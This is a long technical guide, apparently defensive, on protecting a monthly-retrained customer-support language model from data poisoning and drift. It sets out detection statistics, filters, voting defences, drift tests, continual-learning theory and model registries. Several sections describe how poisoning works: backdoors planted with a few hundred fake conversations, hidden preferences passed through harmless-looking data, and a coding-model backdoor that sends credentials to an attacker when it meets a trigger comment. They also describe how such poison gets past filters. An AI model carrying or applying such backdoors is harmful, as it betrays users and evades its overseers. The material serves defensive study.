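To have a 95% chance of catching at least one fake, reviewers need to read about 2,400 conversations, which takes 40 hours at a minute each. If they recognise only half the fakes they read, the chance of catching at least one in a sample of 1,000 drops to about 46%. A sample of 1,000 contains 1.25 fakes on average, so reviewers usually won't see enough of them to notice a pattern, and a single polite complaint that a kettle overheats looks like any other complaint.

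An automatic detector can read the whole batch. Suppose it finds 90% of the fakes (a recall of 90%) and wrongly flags 1% of genuine conversations. It then flags 225 fakes and about 2,000 genuine conversations, so only about 10% of the flagged conversations are fake. That is still a big improvement on random sampling, because an engineer who reads 100 of the flagged conversations will find about ten fakes, enough to show what they have in common.

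| Fakes in the batch | Chance that 1,000 random conversations include one | Fakes the detector misses | Share of flagged conversations that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22% | 5 | 2% |
| 250 | 71% | 25 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 100 | 31% |
| 2,500 | Almost certain | 250 | 53% |

With this detector in place, an attacker has to submit 2,500 fakes to get 250 into the training data. An attack that large is easy to notice, because more than half the flagged conversations are fake and a random sample of 1,000 conversations contains about 12 fakes. The engineers could also discard everything the detector flags, which would remove 1% of their genuine data. They should check what they are discarding first, because if the detector mostly flags angry customers, the new model will be trained on fewer conversations with them.

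These figures depend on the 90% recall. Hu and colleagues argue that filters need near-perfect recall because so few documents are enough to poison a model, and the recall of published detectors is often far below that when the poisoned text looks ordinary.

### Outlier detectors and model judges

An outlier detector converts each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and flags conversations whose embeddings are far from the rest. Simpler versions flag words that are much more common in the batch than in a trusted collection. The basic methods predate 2025 and work well when the trigger is a strange invented word.

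An attacker can also hide poison in combinations of ordinary features. Suppose 8,000 of the conversations mention a certain kettle and 10,000 mention a burning smell. If the two are unrelated, about 400 conversations will mention both. An attacker who can edit the data might raise that to 650 without changing either total. Checks that count one word at a time would find nothing, but the model would learn to connect the kettle with burning. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) proves that such changes leave each feature's frequency unchanged and demonstrates the attack on image generators. Counting every pair of words would reveal the attack in principle, but 1,000 words form 499,500 pairs, and many of those counts change from month to month even without an attack.

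A model judge is a language model that reads each record and decides whether it belongs in the training data. It can identify what a conversation is about, which a word counter can't, but it tends to find only the kinds of problem its instructions describe.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested both kinds of filter in a setting much like the support assistant's, where a company fine-tunes a model on data from its users. Their attack makes the finished model more likely to repeat what other people contributed, rather than planting a backdoor. With 50 poisoned examples, an attacker could recover 8.84% of one model's training questions almost word for word, up from 2.38%. For the support assistant, those questions would be customers' messages. The attack still worked, but less well, when the attacker could only chat with the company's own model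 and had no control over its answers; recovery then reached 3.49% with 100 poisoned records.

For the filtering test, the researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones and tried three outlier detectors and a model judge. They compared them by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines recall with precision, the share of flagged records that really are poisoned. The best detector had a precision of 0.369 and a recall of 0.388:

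F1 = 2 × 0.369 × 0.388 / (0.369 + 0.388) ≈ 0.378

The researchers helped it by setting it to flag 2% of the records, roughly the true share of poison. The model judge scored 0.024, and most of the other combinations found no poison. The judge's failure isn't surprising, because its instructions covered relevance, safety and confidentiality, and the poisoned records were sensible questions on the right subject. It might do better against cruder poison. A detector with a recall of 0.388 would let 153 of the support assistant's 250 fakes into training, more than the German-switching attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo needed.

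### When harmless-looking data carries a trait

Some poisoned data contains nothing a reader would object to. A language model picks each word according to probabilities, and an instruction such as "always answer in German" shifts many of those probabilities slightly, even for unrelated tasks. If the model then writes lists of numbers, the shift subtly affects which numbers it picks. Training a second model to imitate those lists moves its weights in a similar direction, and if it started from the same weights as the first, it can pick up the instructed behavior. Researchers call this subliminal learning.

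In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, write 5,000 lists of numbers while instructed to answer only in German. Every request for a list included the same user name, and the researchers kept only lists of whole numbers. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that Qwen3-8B had written without the instruction, in response to requests that included a different name or no name. After training on the mixture, the model gave German answers to 72% of test questions that mentioned the original name and to none of the others.

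Adding clean data made the poison stronger. Clarke and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on the poisoned lists connects German with the task of writing numbers, because the name and the task always appear together, so the effect doesn't show in ordinary conversation. The clean lists have the same task without the name or the trait, which leaves the name as the explanation for the trait. They found the same effect in a small image classifier that learned to misread digits marked with a white patch. Adding clean digits raised its errors on other marked digits from 9.8% to 60.5%.

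An engineer who trained a trial model on the 5,000 lists alone would have found nothing wrong. A trial therefore has to combine the suspicious records with the clean data that will be used alongside them in the real training run.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, showed that a hidden preference can also pass between different models. In one experiment, they told a model to favour Ronald Reagan, had it write short answers to everyday questions, and removed every answer in which they could detect the preference. The remaining answers looked like an ordinary dataset for teaching a model to be brief. One described an API, a way for programs to exchange data, as "a software intermediary".

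They then tried to clean the data with 11 defences. As a baseline, they removed a random tenth of the records and trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the rest. When asked about its favourites, the model named Reagan 80% of the time. The figure was 64% after a judge given the method and the target had filtered the data, and 60% after another model had reworded every answer. Rewording worked better for the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, cutting the figure from 78% to 24%, but it did not remove the preference. Even a classifier trained on examples of the poison stopped only one of the four versions they tried it on.

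The word-frequency filters and model judges flagged less than 6% of the poisoned records, about the same share as in clean data. They were reasonable filters, since both kinds caught every poisoned record in an older backdoor dataset. Draganov and colleagues think the preference may be transmitted through associations that most models learn in pretraining, but they have not identified which features of the text transmit it. They also did not formally test whether human reviewers could spot the poison.

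This attack depends on the share of poisoned data, which is the main reassurance for the support assistant. In one test, 2,000 poisoned records among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, and most of the experiments used a fully poisoned dataset. A competitor with 250 fake conversations among 200,000 would probably achieve nothing this way, but a supplier who generates most of a company's training data could.

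### Measuring a record's effect on the model

If reading the text isn't enough, engineers can look at what a record does to the model. The oldest approach trains the model with and without the record and rejects the record if it lowers accuracy. For June's batch that would mean 200,000 training runs, so researchers use approximations. One relies on gradients. The gradient for an example lists, for each weight, how much the model's error on that example would change if the weight moved slightly. One training step on a record changes the error on a test question by approximately

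−η × (g_record · g_test)

where η is the learning rate, the two g terms are the gradients, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. If the result is strongly negative, the record pushed the model towards the answer in the test question.

General accuracy is a poor test for poisoning. *PoisonForge* (2026) compared 12 models before and after training on data that was 1% poisoned. Their scores on three standard benchmarks changed by one percentage point on average and never by more than 3.4. Removing one of 250 fake examples is also unlikely to change much, because the model learns the same thing from the other 249.

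Influence tests are more useful when engineers have an example of the bad behaviour. If the assistant wrongly approves a refund in August, they can use that answer as the test case and rank the June conversations by how strongly each influenced it. Before release, they can test a whole source at a time by leaving it out of training. For example, they could train one version without the public dialogues and compare its answers about refunds and product safety with those of the full model, which requires one extra training run.

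Another approach examines a model's internal activations, the numbers it calculates while processing a text. Researchers developed two well-known versions in 2018, mainly for image classifiers. The engineers first train a model on the suspicious data, then run each record through it and save the activations. Activation clustering sorts the records into groups and looks for a small, separate one. The spectral-signature method finds the direction v in which the activations vary most and gives each record a score:

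score = (v · (a − ā))²

Here a is the record's activations and ā is the average of these activations over all records. The engineers then discard the records with the highest scores. If the poisoned records share a trigger, the model may process them similarly even though their texts look different, and that similarity can give them the highest scores.

Draganov and colleagues tested spectral filtering and clustering among 11 defences. GPT-4.1 Mini still named Reagan 78% of the time after spectral filtering, the same as the baseline, and 64% of the time after clustering. The test was hard because the researchers used embeddings from a separate model rather than activations from the model they had trained, and because nearly all the data was poisoned, which left no small, unusual group to find. The methods might do better against 250 similar fakes in an otherwise clean batch.

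### Training separate models and taking a vote

One defence, deep partition aggregation, comes with a mathematical guarantee and doesn't need to recognise poison. Researchers introduced it in 2020 and tested it on image classifiers. Engineers divide the data into groups, train a separate model on each, and use the answer that gets the most votes. They assign each record to a group by its digest, so adding a new record doesn't move any of the others. A fake record can therefore affect only one model's vote.

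Suppose the engineers divide June's 200,000 conversations into 1,001 groups of about 200. They ask the 1,001 models whether a customer qualifies for a refund, and 800 say no while 201 say yes. An attacker who adds 299 fakes can, at worst, change 299 votes. That leaves 501 against 500, and the answer is still no. In general, m added records cannot change the result if

m < (n₁ − n₂) / 2

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the leading answer and the runner-up. The guarantee holds whatever the fakes contain and however well the attacker understands the system. An edited record counts as two changes, because its new digest may put it in a different group.

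Each model will be less accurate because it learns from about 200 conversations instead of 200,000, and every customer question has to go through 1,001 models. Using fewer groups saves money but weakens the protection. With 501 groups, the system can withstand 250 fakes only if all 501 models agree. Voting also needs short answers from a fixed list, because two chatbots can write equally good replies that don't share a sentence, which leaves no matching answers to count. The company could still use this method for a small classifier that decides which refund requests go to a person.

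The guarantee covers only the data that the engineers divide up. If the open-weight base model already contains a backdoor, all 1,001 models start with it and may vote the same way.

### Limiting sources and testing the result

Draganov and colleagues conclude that checks on the data need support from provenance records and from audits of the trained model. The company can use provenance records to limit how much any one person contributes. Because many backdoors depend on the number of poisoned records rather than their share of the data, the limit should be a fixed count, not a percentage. A limit of 1% of the batch per source would allow 2,000 conversations from each. If the company extends its cap of five ratings per account to conversations, an attacker needs 50 accounts to plant 250 fakes. An attacker can also spread the fakes over several months, which a check on June alone won't reveal.

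A limit like this doesn't help with the public collection of dialogues, since one person could have written thousands of them. The company has to trust whoever compiled the collection, or leave it out. Microsoft's security researchers warn in *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) that poisoned datasets and saved models from outside suppliers can cause coding agents to run an attacker's programs. The company can reduce the risk of hidden traits in synthetic data by generating the text itself, with a model whose history it knows.

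Tests of the trained model can catch some of what gets past the filters. When Draganov and colleagues asked their models direct questions, such as what their favourite thing was, a second model judged that something was wrong in every test of the ordinary attack. It also wrongly flagged 30% of tests of a clean model. Direct questions worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that such models behave normally under almost all conditions. A tester who doesn't know the trigger may never type it.

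The company can also limit what a backdoor can do. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they run, regardless of what caused them. If the refund system looks up the purchase date itself, a customer who types the secret phrase might get the assistant to promise a refund, but the system won't pay it.

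## Telling ordinary change from an attack over many cycles

The checks so far look at June's batch mostly by itself. Comparing it with earlier batches can reveal changes that no single conversation shows, such as a rise in complaints about one product. Such a rise is harder to explain than to find, because real or fake customers could cause it.

### Measuring how far a batch has moved

Lenders often use the population stability index, or PSI, to check whether new loan applicants still resemble the people in their credit model's training data. They sort the records into bins and compare each bin's old and new share:

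PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Σ means adding up the results for all the bins, and ln is the natural logarithm. Two identical batches score 0, and any difference between their shares raises the score above 0.

Suppose that 50% of May's conversations had up to three messages, 30% had four to eight, and 20% were longer. In June the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%:

PSI = (−0.10) × ln(0.40/0.50) + 0 + 0.10 × ln(0.30/0.20) ≈ 0.063

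*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the usual rule of thumb that a score below 0.1 means no substantial change and a score of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper threshold at 0.2. June's data passes with either upper threshold, even though a tenth of all conversations have moved from the shortest group to the longest.

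The thresholds are crude because they ignore batch size. The critical review cites research showing that the right cutoff falls as samples grow and rises with the number of bins. With three bins and 200,000 conversations in each month, chance would push the index above 0.00006 only about one month in 20. A score of 0.063 is therefore far too large to be due to chance, though the change may not matter to the model.

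A two-sample test asks whether two sets of records could plausibly come from the same source. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common choice for numerical data, uses the largest gap between two cumulative shares:

D = max |F_June(x) − F_May(x)|

Here F(x) is the share of conversations with x messages or fewer. In the example, D is at least 0.10. For two batches of n records each, D exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n) by chance no more than one time in 20. With 200,000 records in each batch, that cutoff is 0.0043.

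Neither measure would detect 250 poisoned conversations, which make up 0.125% of the batch. If they all moved from the first bin to the third, the shares would be 49.875%, 30% and 20.125%, and the PSI would be about 0.00001, less than chance usually produces. The 250 conversations could change D by at most 0.00125. An attacker would need about 860 fake conversations, all of them long, for their effect alone to reach the cutoff for D.

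Counting conversations in finer bins, such as by product, makes an attack easier to spot. If customers usually start 400 conversations a month about a certain toaster, 250 fake ones raise the count to 650, while random variation would rarely move it by more than 40. But a shop with thousands of products sees jumps like this every month, after a promotion or a faulty delivery, and someone has to find out which ones come from real customers.

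All these tests can also miss a change in the right answers, such as one caused by a shorter returns period. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) distinguishes changes in how inputs relate to correct outputs, like this one, from changes in the inputs themselves, and notes that detecting them typically requires labelled data. The engineers could catch such changes by having staff answer the same 200 questions every month and comparing the answers.

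### Does an abrupt change mean an attack?

In their May 2025 guidance, the NSA and its partners suggest as a rule of thumb that gradual change is more likely to be drift, while a change that is abrupt and dramatic in at least one respect is more likely to be an attempt to compromise the model. They reason that attackers often want large effects quickly.

The same document gives counterexamples in its list of causes of drift, which includes the switch from miles to kilometres and a merger that changes who opens which files. Either can happen overnight. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025), a survey, also describes recurring changes, such as the fraud patterns that spike around Black Friday each year. A November batch that looks alarming compared with October's will look ordinary compared with the previous November's.

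The rule fails in the other direction too. The survey's example of gradual drift is fraudsters who adapt their methods over months, so the change in that case comes from an adversary. Someone who wants to plant 250 fake conversations can submit 25 a month for ten months. If the engineers retrain from a fixed base model each time and reuse the old batches, all 250 end up in the same training run.

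Slow change is especially hard to see when each batch is compared only with the one before. If long conversations gain one percentage point a month at the expense of short ones, the monthly PSI never exceeds 0.0007. After ten months the shares have gone from 50/30/20 to 40/30/30, and the PSI relative to the first batch is 0.063. The engineers should therefore keep at least one old, well-examined batch as a permanent reference. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) describes a similar problem in reinforcement learning, where a detector based on prediction errors misses gradual drift below a certain threshold.

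Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, tested drift alarms under attack. They trained five kinds of classifier on a stream of network traffic from connected devices, poisoned part of the stream, and recorded the alarms from a drift detector that monitors the model's errors. For the simplest classifier, the detector raised 13 alarms on clean data, 13 when 40% of the labels were wrong, and 10 when all of them were wrong, although accuracy had then fallen from 94.2% to 5.8%. The detector responds to changes in the errors, and a model that is wrong from the start may show none.

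Nwokoye and colleagues also counted how many alarms coincided with a poisoned record. For one classifier, one alarm in 24 did when noise was added to 40% of the records, and none did when the labels were wrong. These counts are suspiciously low, since about ten of 24 randomly timed alarms would coincide with a poisoned record, so the matching method may be at fault. They conclude only that a drift alarm doesn't prove poisoning, which the alarms on clean data already support.

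The rule is still useful for deciding how to investigate. If the change is abrupt, the engineers can look for a software update, a price change or a product recall on the day it began. They should confirm the event from a source outside the batch. Even then, they should read some of the conversations, because an attacker can time fakes to coincide with a real recall. If the change is gradual, they can check which accounts it comes from. If long-standing customers account for the rise in toaster complaints, the toaster is probably at fault, but a rise that comes almost entirely from new accounts needs more investigation.

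### Which attacks a defender can withstand

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, study what is possible in principle when a model keeps learning from one batch after another. They call each batch a task. For task t, the system starts from the previous weights, w₍t−1₎, and chooses new weights w that minimise

average error on batch t + ½ ‖w − w₍t−1₎‖²_H

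The second term penalises moving away from the previous version, and the matrix H sets the strength of the penalty in each direction. The support assistant's warm start is roughly this process with one task a month. The defender chooses H and can't go back to old batches. The attacker knows the current weights and data and chooses the poison. The defence succeeds if the model's error approaches the lowest achievable level as tasks accumulate.

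Hu and Duan classify attacks by frequency, size and shift. An attack is frequent if it poisons a constant fraction of batches, such as one in ten, and infrequent if the total number of poisoned batches stays fixed however long training goes on. It is unbounded if the amount of poison per attacked batch grows at least in proportion to the number of batches, and bounded if it grows more slowly. A shifted attack pushes the data in a consistent direction, while a non-shifted one adds noise that averages out to zero.

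| Frequency | Size | Pattern | Result | In the support assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No guarantee | Every month, fake customers report deliveries as a day later than they were |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Either | No guarantee | The false delivery times become more extreme every month |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Either | Error falls to the minimum, with task-to-task verification | Someone replaces most of the data in two batches, then stops |
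| Frequent | Bounded | Non-shifted | Error falls to the minimum, and faster with a special choice of H | Fake customers report times that are too early as often as too late |

The first row matters most, because it covers small, patient attacks. Hu and Duan prove it with a model that consists of a single number. Suppose that number is the average delivery time. The true average is 4 days, and fake reports raise each month's average to 5, a shift Δ of 1. Each update mixes the old estimate with the new data:

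new estimate = c × old estimate + (1 − c) × this month's average

The penalty determines c, which lies between 0 and 1. If c stays the same, the expected error after T cycles is

Δ + cᵀ × (starting error − Δ)

With c = 0.5 and a starting estimate of 10 days, the estimate falls to 7.5 after one cycle and 5.005 after ten. A heavier penalty slows this fall but doesn't stop it. Only setting c to 1 keeps the poison out, but then the model learns nothing and its estimate stays at 10.

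If deliveries really had slowed to 5 days, the company would have the same data as in the attack and would want the model to end up at 5. No rule that uses only the batches can accept the real change and reject the attack. The proof doesn't cover rules that use other information, such as the courier's tracking records, which would show whether deliveries had really slowed.

In the second row, the noise averages out to zero, so its effect on the squared error normally shrinks in proportion to 1/T as batches accumulate. If the attacker increases the variance of the noise in proportion to T, the two changes cancel out and the error never disappears.

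### Comparing two updates in a row

When attacks are infrequent, a large change in the weights may come from a poisoned batch or from a clean batch that repairs earlier damage. Rejecting every batch that causes a large change can therefore block these repairs. Task-to-task verification avoids this by comparing two successive updates.

The delivery example shows how. Suppose an attack in April left the estimate at 8 days, and the May and June batches are clean, with averages of 4. With c = 0.5, May's update lowers the estimate from 8 to 6 and June's lowers it from 6 to 5. Both changes look large, but subtracting half of May's update from June's gives −1 − 0.5 × (−2) = 0. In general,

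June's update − c × May's update = (1 − c) × (June's average − May's average)

April's estimate has dropped out. If poison had raised June's average to 12, June's update would have been +3 and the score would have been 3 + 1 = 4.

In a model with many weights, matrices replace c. The system raises an alarm when the score is well above its recent average. Because it can't identify which of the two batches is bad, it discards the two latest versions and goes back to the one before them. Hu and Duan prove that, with a theoretically derived threshold, the error remaining after K poisoned batches out of T is at most proportional to K²/T, plus a term for ordinary noise that also shrinks as T grows. With twice as many poisoned batches, it would therefore take about four times as many cycles to bring the error down to the same level.

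To test the method, they split the 50,000 training images in each of two standard datasets into 100 batches of 500 and poisoned ten of the batches. For one dataset they trained only a final layer on top of a fixed, pretrained image model, and for the other they trained a small network from scratch. They flagged any score above 2.5 times the average of the previous five, which caught every attack. With the pretrained model, accuracy alone gave no clear sign of the attacks, which is a good reason to monitor the updates themselves. However, the attack on that model was crude, adding 10 to each of the 768 numbers that described an image.

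Several assumptions limit how useful the guarantee is to a company training a language model. Hu and Duan prove it for linear models, for an attacker who changes only the labels, and for clean batches that all follow the same underlying rule, which means the right answers never change. In the delivery example, the system would reject a real jump from 4 days to 12 because it gets the same score as a poisoned one, while an attacker who adds a fraction of a day each month gets only small scores. A backdoor planted with 250 conversations might also barely affect the score, since the theory concerns attacks on overall accuracy.

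The exact method is also hard to apply to large models because it stores three matrices with a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, each matrix would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. A version that needs less memory keeps only the diagonals, but Hu and Duan leave large networks to future work. The number of cycles can also be an obstacle. At one cycle a month, the support assistant would need more than eight years to get through 100 batches, while Cursor, retraining every five hours, would need about three weeks.

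### The damage from a single bad batch

*Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) tests a weaker attacker, who controls one batch and never sees the model or any other data. In one experiment, an image classifier learned ten classes, two at a time, without access to earlier images. The researchers corrupted all the images of one class in the third pair with ordinary effects such as blur. The model could then tell those two classes apart by the corruption instead of by what the images showed.

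The damage spread well beyond that pair. Final accuracy fell from 62.3% to 43.8% on the earlier classes and from 63.9% to 50.2% on the later ones. When the researchers trained a model on all ten classes at once with the same corruption, accuracy on the other eight classes stayed within one point of normal, which favours retraining on old and new batches together. The attack needs a lot of poisoned data. Its effect was much weaker when only 80% of the images in the affected classes were corrupt, so a few hundred fakes among 200,000 conversations wouldn't do this kind of damage.

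Accuracy checks during training may not reveal the problem, because engineers often set aside part of each new batch for testing, and test data taken from a bad batch has the same flaws. Pawlak and colleagues found reasonable accuracy on such test data but much worse accuracy on clean images.

One proposed method saves the weights before each batch, measures how much the model's internal activations change during training, and restores the old weights if the change exceeds a threshold taken from a clean batch. This caught 80% of attacks that corrupted every class in a batch and 60% of attacks that corrupted half the classes. The detector was right about 92.3% of the batches in the first test and 86.2% in the second, but 92% of the batches were clean, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 92%. At the rates in the harder test, out of 100 batches the detector would catch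 about five of the eight bad ones and wrongly reject about 11 good ones. That might be tolerable if an alarm leads to a closer look, but it is a poor basis for discarding batches automatically.

### Warm start or fixed base

A warm start takes less computing. Over a year, training once on each new batch means processing 2.4 million conversations. Restarting from the fixed base each month and training on all the batches so far means processing 200,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 12), or 15.6 million. *TiC-LM* (2025) made a similar comparison for language models trained on years of web pages. Models that continued from earlier weights did better than a series retrained from scratch, and used 62% less computing.

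The main technical drawback is forgetting, where training on new data erodes older skills. The usual remedy is replay, mixing some old data into each update, which *TiC-LM* found essential. Giving every past month equal weight caused the least forgetting. Making half of each update new data was a better compromise, with slightly more forgetting but much better results on the new material. *EvoLM* (2025) found that even modest replay helped. When a model with a billion weights was trained further on up to 50 billion tokens, mixing in 8 billion tokens of the original data kept its general accuracy higher throughout.

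The best share of old data isn't settled. *Replay on Demand* (2026) adjusts the share during training. When it was tested on teaching a model German, fixed shares did no better overall, even with up to 2.27 times as much training. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that text generated by the model itself can replace the original data. This helps a company that never had the original data, but if the model already has a fault, its own text could preserve the fault along with the skills.

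Warm starts can also leave a model less able to learn. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) cites earlier work in which networks that began from trained weights learned faster but did worse on new examples. Its own experiments suggest the problem is smaller when the data changes gradually, as it does for the support assistant in most months.

The important security difference between a fixed base and warm starts is how long contamination lasts. If the engineers discover in September that June's batch was bad, a fixed base lets them train a clean version without it. With warm starts, the July and August versions have inherited whatever the June version learned, so the engineers must go back to May's weights and retrain on the July and August batches.

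Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor but does not reliably remove it. The NSA and its partners suggest outnumbering a small amount of poison with good examples so that the model "forgets" it, and Souly and colleagues saw one backdoor almost vanish after 100,000 clean examples. More recently, in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave three coding models a backdoor that made them send a file of secret credentials to an attacker whenever they met a certain comment in the code. At first it worked every time. After 3,000 steps of clean fine-tuning it still worked 7%, 8% and 20% of the time, and reinforcement learning on ordinary programming tasks left those rates almost unchanged. When the researchers designed the backdoor to resist clean training, the rate for one model was 74% after fine-tuning and 76%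 after reinforcement learning.

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness over several rounds of fine-tuning, while one designed to last kept more than 99%. Methods that keep a model from forgetting old skills also tended to preserve the backdoor. Replay, one such method, therefore has a security drawback, at least when the backdoor is already in the weights.

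In both studies the attacker supplied the model, so the results apply most directly to a company that downloads its base. If that base has a backdoor, restarting from it each cycle brings the backdoor back at full strength, whereas warm starts would gradually weaken an ordinary one. The support assistant's engineers could reasonably use warm starts in most months and retrain from the base every quarter, using only batches that have been around for a while and drawn no complaints. This limits how long a bad batch can affect the model but doesn't fix a bad base.

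### When the model helps write its next batch

The support assistant writes about half of each conversation the engineers export. If it tells customers in June that a kettle is dishwasher-safe and nobody objects, July's model may learn the claim from those answers.

A simple calculation shows how such errors build up. Suppose each cycle introduces new mistakes into a share b of the answers, and a fraction a of the old mistakes return through the training data. The share of wrong answers then settles at

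b / (1 − a)

If each cycle adds 1% new mistakes, the total settles at 2% when half of the old mistakes return and at 10% when nine-tenths do. Staff can lower a, the share that returns, by correcting the answers before training. The loop also affects which questions appear. Customers who get useless answers about warranties may start to phone instead, and the next batch will then contain fewer warranty questions.

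Researchers have mostly studied the extreme case, called model collapse, in which models get worse as they train on generated text over many generations. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) explains that repeated fine-tuning can also cause it. According to the paper, collapse typically appears within a few generations if each cycle has too little fresh real data, and is inevitable if there is none. Models tend to lose rare material first. If one question in 1,000 concerns a certain warranty and a model generates 1,000 examples, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions it (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If none does, a successor trained only on those examples can't learn about the warranty from them.

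Most companies mix real and generated data, and the evidence on mixed data is less clear. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) notes that a well-known study of collapse in image generators covered five to ten generations of purely generated data. Its own experiments cover one to three rounds with up to 50% generated text, conditions under which it says training can still succeed. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) is more cautious, citing evidence that adding a small, fixed proportion of real data doesn't stop collapse and arguing that more is needed than earlier work implied. These findings don't give the support assistant's engineers a safe percentage of generated data.

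Subliminal learning could also carry unwanted traits from one version to the next, because a warm start on the assistant's own answers begins with the weights that produced them. But the traits don't necessarily grow stronger. In related experiments in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), which restarted from the base model each round, the seven traits tested usually faded or held steady. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that subliminal learning is a side effect of low-rank fine-tuning, which trains only an adapter. Many companies fine-tune this way, so they would be exposed even if the argument is right.

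The engineers have an advantage over anyone who trains on web pages, because the company's logs record which messages the assistant wrote. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that earlier studies of collapse offer no procedure for detecting generated text in an unlabelled collection. The engineers can label the assistant's messages, train only on answers that staff have checked, and send some customers straight to human agents every month so that the batch contains fresh human answers to every kind of question.

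Keeping a fixed share of trusted data in each batch also helps against patient attackers, but only in proportion to that share. If a fifth of the delivery reports came from the courier's own records, the estimate in the earlier example would settle at 4.8 days instead of 5. The engineers would gain more by keeping some of those records out of training and comparing them with the rest of the batch. If the courier's records averaged 4 days and the customers' reports averaged 5, the engineers would know in the first month that something was wrong.

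## Recording every version in a model registry

A model registry keeps each version's weights, training data, test results and approver on record in one place. If June's batch turns out to be bad, the engineers have to find May's exact weights and every later version that learned from June's data. A shared folder containing "june_final" and "june_final_2" won't show which file the company tested. Git keeps a reliable history of the training code, but a commit (one saved state of that code) doesn't show whether the resulting model passed its tests or who approved it.

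MLflow, an open-source tool for managing machine learning projects, includes a typical registry. It numbers each version of a model in order, links it to the training run that produced it, and lets engineers add labels such as "validation_status: approved". Some registries also keep their own copy of the model. When an engineer registers a model in the workspace registry from Databricks, a data-platform company, the registry copies the files to a secure location that it manages, so later edits to the training folder don't change the registered copy.

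In the March 2026 revision of its joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre asks organisations to maintain a registry of the specific model versions they have verified, tested and approved. Many teams also register candidates that later fail, which helps them trace faults. Being in the registry then doesn't show that a version was approved, so the release process also has to check its status.

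### A full registry entry

Suppose version 18 of the support assistant is version 17 trained further on the June batch. Its entry might look like this, with each 64-character digest shortened to eight characters.

| Field | Entry for version 18 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c1fe20a, the digest of a manifest | Identifies the files to deploy |
| Tokenizer | 91d407bb | Reveals a change in how the model reads text |
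| Previous version | Version 17, 3ab05d6e | Leads back through earlier warm starts |
| Base model | e8820c4f, with the repository and commit it came from | Connects version 18 to any fault in the base |
| Training data | June batch with corrected distances, root digest 5f6e91c3, and the digests of two older batches for replay | Shows which versions learned from a bad batch |
| Training code | Commit b20d7713 | Shows which script ran |
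| Configuration | d94a1c08, a file with the learning rate and number of passes | Explains differences between runs |
| Random seeds | 4127 for shuffling the data, 88 for everything else | Helps to repeat the run |
| Software and hardware | Digest of the software package, driver version, eight GPUs of a named model | Helps to repeat the run, and to find versions that used faulty software |
| Test results | 91.4% of 2,000 questions correct, and the digest of the full report | Supports the approval |
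| Approval | Release manager's name, 9 July | Shows who took responsibility |
| Expiry | 31 August | Forces a new decision |
| Gaps | The base model's developer doesn't disclose its training data | Separates unknown facts from forgotten ones |

Large models usually come in several files, which can all be covered by one digest of a manifest, a list of the files with the digest of each. The tokenizer, which splits text into numbered tokens, needs its own digest because the weights work only with the numbering used in training. If someone swapped the numbers for "refund" and "replacement", the weights would still match their digest, but the model would treat each word as the other.

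The expiry date guards against a model staying in use because nobody remembered to replace it. With monthly retraining, an expiry date at the end of August allows for one missed cycle. After that, someone has to release a newer version or test version 18 again and extend its approval. An expired approval should trigger a warning rather than shut the assistant down, or customers could lose access because the release manager is on holiday.

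Most of the entry should never change, but the status will. If the company withdraws version 18 in September, an engineer should add a dated line with the reason and leave the July approval visible. Anyone investigating a complaint from August needs to see that the version was approved at the time.

### Names that can point to a different model

MLflow also lets engineers give a version an alias such as "champion", which its documentation calls a "mutable, named reference". If servers load the model by its alias, an engineer can update them all by moving the alias from version 17 to version 18. Names like "latest" and "production" usually work the same way.

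Suppose the engineers test "latest" at two o'clock, another training job finishes at three, and the servers load "latest" at four. The company has released a model that nobody tested. If one server restarts overnight after someone points the name at a different version, it may give different answers from the servers that didn't restart. And if the logs record only that "production" answered a customer in July, nobody can tell in August which version that was.

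Version numbers are safer, but they depend on the registry. MLflow numbers a newly registered model from 1. If an administrator deletes the support assistant's whole entry and creates another with the same name, "version 1" will refer to a different model. A digest doesn't depend on the registry, because anyone can calculate it from the files.

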